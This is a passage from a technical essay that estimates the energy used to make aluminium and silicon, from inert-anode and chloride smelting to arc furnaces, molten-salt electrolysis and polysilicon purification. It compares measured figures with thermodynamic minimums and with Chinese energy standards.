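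Carbon anodes still use carbon efficiently. They consume 4.3 kilowatt-hours of fuel to save 2.9 of electricity, or about two-thirds, whereas a coal-fired power station converts about one-third of its fuel's energy into electricity. Solheim therefore finds that inert anodes raise total carbon dioxide emissions if the smelter's electricity comes from coal, and make little difference if it comes from gas. As with blast furnaces, a solar-powered industry with spare carbon could build fewer panels by keeping carbon anodes.

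For an automated industry, the smaller cell may matter as much as the energy. The modelled retrofit makes as much aluminium as the original cell, 2,755 kilograms a day, in a shell half as long. Solheim also expects inert-anode cells to take up much less space. These cells need no anode factory either.

### What ELYSIS and others have built

ELYSIS, a joint venture of the aluminium producers Alcoa and Rio Tinto, has the largest cell without carbon anodes. It first made metal in a 100,000-ampere cell in November 2021, according to CIM Magazine. In November 2025, ELYSIS (2025) announced that it had started a 450,000-ampere cell at the end of a production line in Rio Tinto's smelter at Alma, Quebec. Many large modern cells carry that much current. The company plans several years of tests and hopes the technology will be mature by the end of the decade.

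Rio Tinto is building a separate demonstration plant at its Arvida works, also in Quebec, with ten of the smaller 100,000-ampere cells. In May 2026 the Canadian government promised 100 million Canadian dollars towards the project's 440 million cost, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Joly announces $100 million investment to transform Canada's aluminum sector* (2026). Fastmarkets reports a planned capacity of up to 2,500 tonnes a year, with first production by 2027.

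ELYSIS does not appear to have published an energy figure by late 2026. Its chief executive, François Perras, told Gallucci, in *Aluminum giants hit major milestone with low-carbon production*, that the technology's energy use is in "a similar bracket" to that of conventional cells. He was describing both a target and results so far. The upright electrodes make the claim credible, but "similar" could cover a difference of 1 or 2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. The company also claims 15 per cent lower operating costs, but this is weak evidence about energy use because long-lived anodes also save labour and materials.

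The Arvida plan gives weak evidence about current efficiency. By Faraday's law, ten cells at 100,000 amperes could make at most 2,940 tonnes a year, so the planned 2,500 tonnes is 85 per cent of the maximum. Downtime and lost current together account for the other 15 per cent. If all of that were lost current, the cells would need 12 per cent more electricity per tonne than cells running at the same voltage with 95 per cent current efficiency.

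The Russian producer RUSAL has made 6,000 tonnes of aluminium with inert anodes and sold it as standard commercial grades, according to Mail.ru's *РУСАЛ запустил в работу электролизер с технологией инертного анода на замену ЭкоСодерберга*. This is good evidence that the anodes can dissolve slowly enough to keep the metal clean, which Solheim doubted in 2019, but it doesn't settle how much energy the cells use. The producer Trimet and the Icelandic company Arctus began commissioning much smaller cells of 10,000 amperes in Germany in August 2024, according to Light Metal Age.

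### Electrolysis of aluminium chloride

Another way to keep the anode from burning is to remove the oxygen before electrolysis. Alcoa worked on this from the 1960s into the 1980s. Its process made alumina react with carbon and chlorine, then split the resulting aluminium chloride in a bath of molten salt:

2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C + 6 Cl₂ → 4 AlCl₃ + 3 CO₂

4 AlCl₃ → 4 Al + 6 Cl₂

The chlorine goes back to the first step. The two reactions add up to the one in a Hall–Héroult cell, so they consume the same amount of carbon. In theory the chloride route needs more electricity, because the first step gives off some of the carbon's energy as heat before the cell can use it. The minimum at room temperature, calculated from standard free energies, is 6.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium, against 5.1 for a Hall–Héroult cell.

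Real cells may reverse that order. Øye (2019, *Could the chloride process replace the Hall-Héroult process in aluminium production?*) gives 9.6 kilowatt-hours for the chloride process and 13.4 for Hall–Héroult. The chloride cell is more compact and runs at about 720 °C instead of 960 °C, and its graphite anodes release chlorine without burning. Adding 3.05 kilowatt-hours for the carbon brings the chloride total to about 12.7, excluding the energy to run the chlorination plant. *Sustainability of Different Aluminium Production Technologies* (2024), another SINTEF comparison, also finds that the chloride process needs the least electricity.

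The process never became commercially competitive, and Øye notes that little information is available from industrial use. Impurities and moisture cause unwanted reactions, and many of the chlorine compounds are toxic. Solheim identifies chlorination as the apparent bottleneck.

Avoiding the alumina refinery, which uses 5.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium, might bring a larger gain. In principle, a plant could chlorinate bauxite or clay directly and separate the metals as chlorides, since aluminium chloride turns to gas at only 180 °C. But the iron oxide in bauxite would react with the aluminium chloride and destroy it, so the plant would first have to turn the iron into a sulphide and then into a chloride that stays solid.

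Norsk Hydro is now developing a version called HalZero at Porsgrunn in Norway (Uko, 2026, *'Zero-emission' aluminum production switches up the chemical equation*). The test facility made its first aluminium in the third quarter of 2026, according to Norsk Hydro's *Solid results and strong performance* (2026). The company presents this as a demonstration of the electrolysis beyond laboratory scale, so the result provides less evidence about chlorination.

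HalZero is unlikely to keep the whole energy advantage of Alcoa's process. Hydro plans to recycle the carbon as well as the chlorine and emit only oxygen, so the plant must turn its carbon dioxide back into something that can react with alumina. Turning it back into carbon would take at least 3.05 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of aluminium. If that step were about 60 per cent efficient, like HYBRIT's water electrolysers, it would take 5.1 kilowatt-hours and bring the total to at least 14.7, which is between the two estimates for inert anodes.

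### Reduction with carbon alone

Carbothermic reduction needs no electrolysis. An electric furnace heats alumina with carbon until the carbon takes the oxygen:

Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 2 Al + 3 CO

Room-temperature data suggest that heat alone can drive the reaction of alumina with carbon only above about 2,000 °C. With no heat losses, making a kilogram of aluminium this way takes 6.9 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity and carbon containing 6.1 kWh of chemical energy, a total of 13.0 kWh. Of this, 4.4 kWh remains in the carbon monoxide produced, which another plant could burn. Heating the metal and gas to 2,000 °C takes about 1.7 kWh more, unless the plant recovers that heat.

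The furnace would be much more compact than rows of electrolysis cells, but at such temperatures some of the aluminium combines with carbon to form aluminium carbide, which the plant has to separate from the metal. Some aluminium also leaves as vapour with the carbon monoxide and turns back into alumina as the gas cools. The plant has to capture this vapour and return it to the furnace, or it loses the metal and the energy spent on it. According to Solheim, Alcoa and the Norwegian company Elkem worked on carbothermic aluminium for many years before they suspended the project.

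## Silicon from the arc furnace

Nearly all silicon comes from carbothermic reduction, the method that Alcoa and Elkem tried for aluminium. An electric furnace heats quartz with carbon to produce metallurgical-grade silicon, which is 98 to 99.5 per cent pure. Manufacturers can use it as it is for alloys and silicones, but must purify it further for solar cells and chips.

Making silicon takes at least 8.47 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. *Emerging Technologies for Decarbonizing Silicon Production* (Hoover, Bell and Rippy, 2024) reports that furnaces use 11 to 13 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram, so the process looks about 70 per cent efficient if only electricity is counted. Including the carbon's energy lowers the efficiency to about a third, because most of that energy leaves the furnace in a gas that burns above it without being used.

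### Inside the furnace

A large silicon furnace is a steel pot more than ten metres across. Three carbon electrodes, each about 1.5 metres thick, reach down into a bed of quartz, coal, coke, charcoal and woodchips. They carry 50,000 to 100,000 amperes at only 150 to 300 volts. The bed covers the electrode tips, so engineers call this a submerged-arc furnace. The arcs heat the space around the tips to about 2,000 °C, and liquid silicon runs out through a hole near the bottom.

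The overall reaction looks simple:

SiO₂ + 2 C → Si + 2 CO

Room-temperature data suggest that heat alone could drive it above about 1,640 °C. But silicon that touches carbon turns into silicon carbide (SiC), so the furnace has to keep the two apart. It does this by using up the carbon in the cooler upper part of the bed, where silicon monoxide gas (SiO) rising from below turns it into carbide:

SiO + 2 C → SiC + CO

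The carbide sinks into the hot zone with the remaining quartz. There, quartz reacts with some of the silicon to make more silicon monoxide, which reacts with the carbide to make silicon. The two steps add up to

SiO₂ + SiC → Si + SiO + CO

This is why the furnace has to be so hot. *The (love & hate) role of entropy in process metallurgy* (2020), a paper from Elkem and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives 1,870 °C as the minimum temperature for this combined reaction. Other calculations put the minimum for making silicon at about 1,810 °C if silicon monoxide makes up two-thirds of the gas.

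For each atom of silicon the hot zone produces, another leaves as silicon monoxide gas. The upper bed has to capture this gas, which it does best by reacting it with carbon. Some of the gas instead condenses into a mixture of silicon and quartz, which releases four times as much heat as the reaction with carbon, according to *Pilot-Scale Silicon Production Using SiC as Reduction Material* (Voldsund, Wegge and colleagues, 2026). The extra heat makes the remaining gas harder to capture, and the sticky condensate glues the bed together until operators break it up.

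Some of the silicon monoxide escapes, burns in the air above the bed and becomes fine silica dust. Filters collect the dust and concrete makers buy it, but the furnace loses 10 to 20 per cent of the silicon in the quartz this way. Turning quartz into silicon monoxide takes about 700 kilojoules per mole, almost the same as turning it into silicon. A furnace that loses 15 per cent of its silicon as dust therefore needs about 18 per cent more electricity per kilogram of silicon than one that loses none.

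### The ideal furnace and a real one

As calculated earlier, an ideal furnace takes in 6.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of silicon, plus 0.86 kilograms of carbon containing another 7.8 kilowatt-hours of energy. Splitting a mole of quartz takes 911 kilojoules, and forming two moles of carbon monoxide releases 221. The electricity supplies the difference. Only 2.2 kilowatt-hours of the carbon's energy helps to split the quartz, and the other 5.6 leaves in the carbon monoxide. An aluminium cell gets more energy from its carbon because the anode burns all the way to carbon dioxide inside the cell.

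The silicon and gas also carry heat out of the furnace. Including that heat, Voldsund and colleagues put the theoretical electricity use at about 8.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of silicon when no silicon escapes. The breakdown below applies this figure to a furnace that uses 12 kilowatt-hours per kilogram and loses 15 per cent of its silicon as fume.

| Where the electricity goes | kWh per kg of silicon |
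|---|---|
| The reaction, with cold products | 6.8 |
| Heat in the liquid silicon and hot gas | 1.6 |
| Silicon monoxide that escapes | 1.5 |
| Walls, cooling water and power supply (the remainder) | 2.1 |
| Total | 12.0 |

Real furnaces also use more carbon than the reaction needs. Hoover and colleagues give direct emissions of 4.7 to 5 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilogram of silicon, which contain about 1.3 kilograms of carbon. Some of that carbon burns on top of the bed before it can react, some leaves the coal and wood as volatile matter, and 0.05 to 0.1 kilograms comes from the electrodes. Counted as pure carbon, the 1.3 kilograms holds about 12 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy, as much as the furnace uses in electricity.

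The furnace therefore uses about 24 kilowatt-hours of delivered energy per kilogram of silicon, or 2.8 times the minimum. Ore preparation adds little to this total, because quartz is usually more than 99 per cent silicon dioxide as mined and doesn't need a refining step like the one that produces alumina for aluminium.

### Why even a perfect furnace wastes half

Takla, Kamfjord and colleagues (2013), in *Energy and exergy analysis of the silicon production process*, compared industrial furnaces with an ideal one.

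| Process | Exergy efficiency |
|---|---|
| Industrial furnace | 0.33 ± 0.02 |
| Industrial furnace, with power from waste heat | 0.41 ± 0.03 |
| Ideal furnace | 0.51 |
| Ideal furnace, using all the work available from off-gas at 800 °C | 0.71 |

Even an ideal furnace, with pure quartz and graphite, no side reactions and no heat loss through its walls, has an exergy efficiency of only 0.51. *Calculation of exergy for simplified silicon production process* (2019) gives a similar balance. Each mole of silicon takes 877 kilojoules of electricity and 827 kilojoules of exergy in the materials, nearly all of it in the carbon. The products hold 895 kilojoules, or 52.5 per cent of the total. The rest is lost because the carbon monoxide burns in the open and its heat escapes.

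Using the off-gas heat raises the ideal figure from 0.51 to 0.71. After the carbon monoxide has burned, the gas carries about 660 kilojoules of heat per mole of silicon. As it cools from 800 °C to room temperature, it can deliver at most about half of that heat as work, or about 330 kilojoules. That is a fifth of the exergy supplied, which accounts for the increase.

Burning the gas is itself wasteful, as it was in the steelworks. If we collected the ideal furnace's carbon monoxide unburnt and counted it as a product, the furnace's exergy efficiency would be a little over 0.8.

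Fume, heat loss, electrical resistance and the extra carbon lower an industrial furnace's efficiency from 0.51 to 0.33. If silicon is the only product counted, 0.33 implies an input of about 26 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, close to the 24 calculated above. Generating power from the waste heat adds 0.08 to the efficiency, or about 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of silicon.

Later measurements agree with the lower figures. *Exergy based efficiency indicators for the silicon furnace* (Børset, Kolbeinsen and colleagues, 2015) found 0.30 for a new furnace with two mixtures of carbon materials. Two of those researchers had also worked on the 2013 study. *Influence of carbothermic reduction on submerged arc furnace energy efficiency* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2016) is a more independent check, and it found 0.27 to 0.35.

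*The (love & hate) role of entropy in process metallurgy* suggests a much higher figure, about 0.7, for the best available technology. This is hard to believe, because it would put a working plant almost level with the ideal furnace and a perfect heat engine. *Energy scenarios for silicon production* (2019) can also mislead, because it lists 18 per cent for coal power beside 51 per cent for hydropower. Coal power would lower the ideal furnace's figure only to about 26 per cent, and 18 per cent fits an ordinary furnace running on coal power.

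Better furnace operation can close only part of the gap, and the furnace gas offers a larger opportunity. *Energy Dissipation and Recovery in the Context of Silicon Production* (2015), a doctoral thesis, uses a narrower indicator of how well a furnace turns its power into silicon. Industrial furnaces scored 0.38 to 0.41 against an upper limit of 0.51, so they already reach about three-quarters of what the process allows.

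### Recovering energy from the gas

Chen and colleagues found that 47 to 55 per cent of all the energy supplied to their furnace left as heat in the off-gas. They calculated that a generator could recover up to 2.7 megawatts, or 23 per cent of the furnace's electricity. For a furnace that uses 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of silicon, 23 per cent would be 2.8 kilowatt-hours, somewhat more than Takla and colleagues' result implies. A well-run large furnace can use as little as 10.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram. If it used the same amount of carbon and recovered 2.5 kilowatt-hours as electricity, its net energy use would be about 20 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, still 2.4 times the minimum.

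*Thermal energy storage for increased waste heat recovery*, a study of a Norwegian plant, reports that sudden releases of hot gas often force the operators to throttle the steam. A steam accumulator could store the surplus. The heat in the silicon itself is less promising. The thesis describes a thermoelectric generator that produced at most 160 watts per square metre from silicon as it was cast.

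Keeping the carbon monoxide unburnt would save more, but silicon furnaces need open or partly open hoods because operators have to reach the bed to stoke it, and silicon monoxide would condense in a closed gas system and clog it. Elkem's solution is to split the process in two. One reactor turns quartz and carbon into silicon carbide and nearly pure carbon monoxide, and an arc furnace then makes silicon from the carbide and more quartz. About two-thirds of the carbon leaves the first reactor as usable gas, which in the ideal case holds 3.7 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of silicon.

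Voldsund and colleagues tested the second stage in a small furnace running at about 130 kilowatts. Over five campaigns they raised the share of the reducing carbon supplied as carbide from zero to about 60 per cent, and electricity use fell from 34.0 to 11.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of silicon. Some of that fall came from better operation. The first campaign recovered only 48 per cent of the silicon, partly because the team had not worked out how to stoke and charge the furnace, while the last recovered about 90 per cent. The 11.8 figure also leaves out the energy for making the carbide, which would be at least 3.7 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of silicon with that mixture. However, the pilot furnace lost more than half of its heat, and a full-sized furnace would lose much less. The tests show that the furnace can run on carbide, but not yet that the two stages together save energy.

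Elkem also wants to use hydrogen to turn the off-gas back into solid carbon. Recycling all the carbon from an ordinary furnace takes four molecules of hydrogen per silicon atom. HYBRIT's electrolysers use 55 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, so the hydrogen would take 15.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of silicon, twice the energy in the carbon it replaces. Recycling only the carbon monoxide from the two-stage process would take 5.3 kilowatt-hours, about the same as the energy in the carbon it replaces. Charcoal is another option for an industry without coal. Hoover and colleagues describe an Elkem plant in Paraguay that makes ferrosilicon, an alloy of iron and silicon, entirely with charcoal from its own eucalyptus trees.

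### Electrolysis

A cell that splits quartz into silicon and oxygen needs no carbon. Jahrsengene and Osen (2026), in *Electrowinning of Silicon using SiO2*, a review from SINTEF, put the minimum energy for such a cell at 9.55 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of silicon. This is about 1.1 kilowatt-hours above the floor because it includes heating the quartz to 1,000 °C and all the heat the reaction absorbs. With a carbon anode, the minimum electricity is 5.63 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

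A real cell would need considerably more. Jahrsengene and Osen assume 3 volts and a current efficiency of 80 per cent, which gives about 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Experiments with oxygen-producing anodes in a fluoride melt needed 3.4 to 4.2 volts. At the same current efficiency, those voltages would require 16 to 20 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

Some laboratory claims are much lower. Hoover and colleagues cite 7 to 9 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for a cell with molten calcium chloride and a titanium oxide anode at 850 °C. The lower end is below the floor, so it can't be the total energy for splitting quartz. Outside heat can reduce the electricity a cell needs, but 7 kilowatt-hours would still leave nothing for overpotential or resistance. *Techno-Economic Comparison of Molten-Salt Electrolysis and Carbothermic Reduction* (2026) adopts the upper figure of 9 for an industrial plant, but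 its assumptions of 2.5 volts and 90 per cent current efficiency give 10.6. Even 10.6 leaves only about 1 kilowatt-hour for the cell's heat losses.

Jahrsengene and Osen conclude that electrolysis will probably use more energy than today's furnaces. This is true of electricity, but the furnace also consumes carbon containing 12 kilowatt-hours of energy. Counting both electricity and carbon as delivered energy, a cell using 14 kilowatt-hours would use about 40 per cent less than the furnace. The same distinction between electricity and total delivered energy settled much of the argument over inert anodes for aluminium.

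Whether such a cell can work on an industrial scale is uncertain. Quartz dissolves slowly in molten salts, and in one study the electrical signals from dissolved silicon were still growing hours after the researchers added the quartz. Below 1,414 °C the silicon forms as a solid that conducts poorly and comes out coated with salt. Molten oxides run hot enough to make liquid silicon, but the silicon floats on the melt, where oxygen can attack it. The oxides also conduct poorly. An early experiment needed 16 volts and had a current efficiency of 15 to 22 per cent, so it used about 300 to 400 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. It ran at only 2 amperes, so it is a poor guide to how much energy a large cell would use.

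### Hydrogen, aluminium and magnesium

Hydrogen can remove oxygen from iron ore but not, in practice, from quartz. Carbon works because its reaction with quartz turns solids into gas, and the large rise in entropy drives the reaction at high temperature. Hydrogen is already a gas, and each molecule becomes one molecule of steam, so the entropy rises much less. The reaction would therefore need an impractically hot furnace. Hoover and colleagues put the temperature needed at more than 2,400 °C, while *The (love & hate) role of entropy in process metallurgy* finds the reaction still unfavourable at 3,000 °C.

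Hydrogen can remove one of silica's two oxygen atoms and leave silicon monoxide, which methane could then turn into silicon carbide. But the first step needs 5.6 kilowatt-hours of heat per kilogram of silicon, and making the hydrogen takes another 3.9 at HYBRIT's rate. Even if every molecule of hydrogen reacts, the total of 9.5 is already above the minimum energy for making silicon, with half of the oxygen still to be removed.

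Aluminium and magnesium bind oxygen more tightly than silicon does, so they can take it from quartz easily:

3 SiO₂ + 4 Al → 3 Si + 2 Al₂O₃

SiO₂ + 2 Mg → Si + 2 MgO

The energy used to make these metals must be included in the total for silicon. Making a kilogram of silicon takes either 1.28 kilograms of aluminium, which need at least 10.4 kilowatt-hours to produce, or 1.73 kilograms of magnesium, which need at least 11.3. Both figures exceed the minimum of 8.47 kilowatt-hours for splitting quartz directly, and the difference leaves the reaction mostly as heat. With aluminium from today's smelters, the electricity and anode carbon come to about 23.6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of silicon if the plant returns its alumina to the smelter. Using fresh alumina from bauxite would raise the total to about 31.

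Using scrap aluminium to make silicon could save energy, but, as with steel, a rapidly growing industry would have little scrap to use. The European project SisAl Pilot set out to make silicon from secondary aluminium and quartz at pilot scale, according to CORDIS's *Innovative pilot for Silicon production with low environmental impact*. One source of secondary aluminium is dross, a mixture of metal and oxide that aluminium works skim off as waste.

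| Route to metallurgical-grade silicon | Delivered energy, kWh/kg | Multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Arc furnace | 24 | 2.8 |
| Arc furnace, with power from waste heat | 22 | 2.6 |
| Molten-salt electrolysis at 3 volts | 14 | 1.7 |
| Molten-salt electrolysis at 3.4 to 4.2 volts | 16–20 | 1.9–2.4 |
| Reduction with newly smelted aluminium | 24 | 2.8 |

Of these alternatives, only electrolysis could save much energy, but it would need far more equipment. A 20-megawatt arc furnace with an area of 38 square metres makes about 40 tonnes of silicon a day, or roughly a tonne per square metre. A large aluminium cell makes about 46 kilograms of metal per square metre a day. In one plant model that Jahrsengene and Osen cite, silicon cells with upright electrodes need slightly less space than aluminium cells for the same output, so they would need about 20 times the area of an arc furnace. *Techno-Economic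 Comparison of Molten-Salt Electrolysis and Carbothermic Reduction* estimates that an electrolysis plant would cost 2 to 3.6 times as much to build per tonne of annual capacity.

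## Purifying silicon for solar cells and chips

Silicon from the arc furnace still contains about 1 per cent of impurities, and solar cells need it more than a million times purer. According to *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), solar-grade silicon may contain at most about five atoms of phosphorus and similar elements, and one of boron or aluminium, for every billion silicon atoms. The strictest grade for chips allows about a hundredth of these amounts. Even traces of these elements change how well silicon conducts electricity.

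Most plants reach this purity by turning the silicon into a liquid compound, distilling it and turning it back into silicon. The product is called polysilicon because it consists of many small crystals. Brailovsky and colleagues put the electricity for solar-grade polysilicon at 60 to 71 kilowatt-hours per kilogram in 2023, about five times what the arc furnace uses to make the silicon. The thermodynamic minimum for the purification is almost zero by comparison.

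### The minimum work of purification

Mixing two substances increases their entropy, so separating them takes work. For an ideal mixture in which impurities make up a fraction x of the atoms, the minimum work per mole is

W = −RT [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

Here R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. For silicon with 1 per cent impurities at 25 °C, W is 139 joules per mole. A kilogram of silicon contains about 35.6 moles, so purifying it takes at least 5 kilojoules, or 0.0014 kilowatt-hours. That is about one six-thousandth of the 8.47 kilowatt-hours needed to make a kilogram of silicon from quartz.

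Removing the last traces of impurity adds very little to the minimum energy. As the silicon gets cleaner, the work per impurity atom rises only logarithmically, while the number of impurity atoms left to remove falls in direct proportion to their concentration. Going from one part per million to perfect purity takes at least 1.3 joules per kilogram of silicon.

The formula treats iron, aluminium, boron and the other impurities as one substance. This makes no difference if they leave the silicon together as a mixture. Also separating five equally common impurities from one another would add 1.4 kilojoules per kilogram of silicon. The formula also assumes, more doubtfully, that the mixture is ideal, meaning that silicon holds the impurity atoms no more tightly than they hold one another. But even if removing them took an extra 100 kilojoules per mole of impurity, the minimum would rise by only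 0.01 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

### The Siemens process

The usual method is the Siemens process, which purifies silicon as trichlorosilane (SiHCl₃), a liquid that boils at 32 °C. The plant makes it by reacting powdered furnace silicon with hydrogen chloride at about 300 °C:

Si + 3 HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂

About a tenth of the silicon becomes silicon tetrachloride (SiCl₄) instead, which boils at 57 °C. Distillation separates the two and leaves most metals behind, because their chlorides boil at much higher temperatures. Boron and phosphorus are harder to remove, since their chlorides have boiling points closer to those of the silicon compounds, at about 13 and 76 °C. Solar-grade material goes through three rounds of distillation and electronic-grade material through five.

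The purified vapour then enters a bell-shaped reactor with hydrogen. Inside, an electric current heats thin silicon rods to about 1,100 °C, and new silicon grows on them:

SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3 HCl

The rods start 20 millimetres thick and reach 150 to 180 millimetres before workers take them out and break them up. Much of the gas leaves without depositing any silicon, so the plant cools it, separates its components and reuses them. Hydrogen returns to the reactor, and hydrogen chloride goes back to the first step. Silicon tetrachloride reacts with hydrogen and more furnace silicon to make trichlorosilane, as RatedPower's *What is polysilicon and how is it made?* describes.

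Deposition reverses the reaction that makes trichlorosilane. It absorbs about 2.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of silicon, based on standard heats of formation, and making the trichlorosilane releases the same amount. The chemistry of the whole cycle therefore needs no net energy, but the heat is released at a much lower temperature than the rods require.

Brailovsky and colleagues, whose study the German polysilicon producer Wacker commissioned, estimate the electricity for each step.

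| Step | Solar grade, kWh/kg | Electronic grade, kWh/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Making trichlorosilane | 9 | 9 |
| Distillation | 0 (uses waste heat) | 0 (uses waste heat) |
| Deposition on hot rods | 35 | 66 |
| Gas recovery, hydrogen supply and other equipment | 16 | 16 |
| Extra etching | – | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 92 |

### Hot rods and cold walls

Deposition uses more electricity than the rest of the plant because the glowing rods lose heat to the vessel's cooled walls. The walls have to stay cool, or silicon would grow on them too and the hot metal could contaminate the product.

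At 1,100 °C, a silicon surface radiates roughly 140 kilowatts per square metre, assuming it emits 70 per cent as much as a perfect black surface. Solar-grade rods can grow at up to 1.9 millimetres an hour. If that refers to their diameter, each square metre of surface gains 2.2 kilograms of silicon an hour. A single rod in a cold, black vessel would then need about 64 kilowatt-hours per kilogram just to replace the heat it radiates. Real reactors use 35 to 45 kilowatt-hours per kilogram because they hold many rods, which radiate partly onto one another, and because the walls reflect some of the heat.

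Larger reactors and shinier walls reduce the loss. TaiyangNews' *Energy And Scale Reshape Polysilicon Manufacturing* reports that improved designs, including silver-plated reactors, cut power consumption by more than half. The claim comes from an industry presentation that gives no baseline, so it is unlikely to apply to plants that already use 35.

Growing the rods faster also saves energy, because the reactor loses heat for fewer hours per kilogram. Speed and efficiency rarely go together like this for an industry trying to double quickly, and they don't in electrolysis. But the rods have to grow evenly, and the richer gas mixture that speeds up growth also makes the temperature and thickness less uniform.

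That limit explains most of the extra energy for electronic-grade silicon. Its rods need a smoother, more even structure, so they grow at about 1 millimetre an hour. At the same rate of heat loss, energy use rises from 35 kilowatt-hours to 35 × 1.9, or about 66. The extra distillation adds no electricity in this estimate because it runs on waste heat.

Brailovsky and colleagues made two other estimates for electronic-grade silicon. Extending past trends from 2002 gives 110 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Dividing companies' reported electricity use by their estimated output gives 124 to 166, assuming all the electricity goes to polysilicon. If only 90 per cent does, the range falls to 102 to 124. Because this estimate depends so much on one assumption, it is weak evidence, and the step-by-step figure of 92 may be the better guide to a well-run plant. Some special products need nearly 200.

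Plants recover 70 to 85 per cent of the energy supplied to the rods as useful heat, mostly for the distillation columns. Distillation therefore uses a lot of energy, even though it has no separate electricity supply. At typical Chinese rates, the recovered heat comes to about 34 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of silicon, enough to boil more than a hundred molecules of trichlorosilane for every silicon atom produced. The columns need this much because they condense most of their vapour and boil it again, and because much of the trichlorosilane goes round the plant several times. If the rods lost no heat, the columns would need another heat source, so the net saving would be much smaller than 35 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

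### What Chinese plants use, and what the law allows

*中国光伏产业发展路线图（2024-2025 年）*, the China Photovoltaic Industry Association's roadmap (刘, 江 and colleagues), gives an average electricity use of 54.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of silicon for rod plants in 2024, of which 41.5 went to deposition. Total energy use was 7.4 kilograms of coal equivalent per kilogram of silicon. Chinese rules count a kilowatt-hour at the meter as 0.1229 kilograms of coal, so this total is delivered energy and converts to 60 kilowatt-hours. Purchased steam accounts for nearly all of the difference between total energy and electricity use.

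These plants have improved faster than steelworks or smelters. The association's electricity figure was 71 in 2018, and it expects 49 by 2030. China Electronics News reports that steam use fell by 62 per cent between 2021 and 2025. Brailovsky and colleagues attribute part of the fall in electricity use to a newer process that makes granules instead of rods. The newer process can't explain the 2024 average, which covers only rod plants. 刘 and colleagues attribute the latest improvement to larger reactors and thicker starting rods.

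China also limits polysilicon plants' energy use by law. OPIS's *China Tightens Polysilicon Energy Standards, Industry Split on Impact* gives the limits in force in 2025 as 7.5, 8.5 and 10.5 kilograms of coal equivalent for the three grades, so an average plant already met the strictest limit. A much tighter standard for solar-grade polysilicon only, GB 29447-2026, replaces the current one on 1 January 2027. Existing plants will have to meet its third grade and new plants its second.

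| Plants | Coal equivalent, kg/kg | Delivered energy, kWh/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Rod plants, 2024 average | 7.4 | 60 |
| Rod plants, 2025 average | 6.8 | 55 |
| Existing rod plants, limit from 2027 | 6.3 | 51 |
| New rod plants, limit from 2027 | 5.5 | 45 |
| Existing granule plants, limit from 2027 | 4.6 | 37 |
| New granule plants, limit from 2027 | 4.0 | 33 |

The 2025 average comes from OPIS's *China Tightens Energy Standards for Polysilicon, Wafers*, which also reports a forecast of 6.5 for 2026. At that level, the average for rod plants would still exceed the 2027 limit. pv magazine's *China adopts tougher mandatory energy limits for polysilicon plants* (2026) cites an industry estimate that about 45 per cent of capacity could comply. Fang's *Polysilicon energy standard issued* (2026) gives 60 per cent, but excludes idle plants, which tend to be older.

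Some producers publish only their electricity use, which makes them look more efficient than they are. Tongwei, a large Chinese producer, reported 46 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for 2024. OPIS converts this to 5.65 kilograms of coal equivalent and calls it comfortably below the limit of 6.3. If electricity made up 90 per cent of Tongwei's energy, which Fang gives as the industry average, the total would be 6.28. A plant that buys no steam would use less, so the true figure is probably between 5.65 and 6.28.

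### Granules instead of rods

The newer process uses a fluidised bed, in which rising gas keeps small silicon grains moving like a boiling liquid. The gas is silane, a compound of silicon and hydrogen, which breaks down on the surface of the grains:

SiH₄ → Si + 2 H₂

The bed runs at about 700 °C, according to the Chinese producer GCL. A surface at that temperature radiates a quarter as much heat as one at 1,100 °C. Small grains also give the silicon far more surface to grow on than rods do, and the reactor can run continuously. GCL told TaiyangNews that its reactors run for more than 200 days at a time.

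GCL reported using 13.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of granular silicon in December 2024, about a quarter of the average for rods. But a granule plant has little waste heat for its distillation columns and must buy steam. 刘 and colleagues put its steam use at roughly 23 kilograms per kilogram of silicon, about three times that of a rod plant. That steam carries around 17 kilowatt-hours of energy, more than the plant uses as electricity.

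Fang's figure for total energy agrees with this. Existing granule plants use 3.7 to 4.2 kilograms of coal equivalent, or 30 to 34 kilowatt-hours. If 13.8 of those kilowatt-hours are electricity, 16 to 20 are left for heat. Granules therefore save about 40 to 50 per cent of the delivered energy, compared with 75 per cent of the electricity. GCL claims a saving of about half. An industry with spare heat at the right temperature, for example from a silicon furnace, could use it to replace some of the steam.

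Granules had 14.4 per cent of the Chinese market in 2024, and the association expects them to have 23.9 per cent by 2030. It says this growth depends partly on wider acceptance among customers. The production steps listed in the new standard suggest what the difficulties are. Granules need dust and hydrogen removed and their surfaces polished, and the list for rods includes none of these steps.

### Refining without chlorides

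A plant could also purify silicon without turning it into a gas or a volatile liquid. Producers of upgraded metallurgical silicon melt silicon from the furnace, treat it with slag or gas, and let it solidify slowly from one end. Most metal impurities stay in the liquid and collect at the end that solidifies last, which producers can saw off.

Melting a kilogram of silicon takes only about 0.85 kilowatt-hours, so a few rounds of melting and slow freezing should use much less energy than the Siemens process, even in an inefficient furnace. Slow freezing removes iron extremely well because the concentration in the solid is only about one hundred-thousandth of that in the liquid, but for boron it is about 80 per cent. Reducing boron from 10 parts per million to one part per billion by freezing alone would therefore take 41 rounds, even if none of the removed boron returned to the silicon. Melting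 the silicon that many times would use 35 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, as much as the hot rods in the Siemens process.

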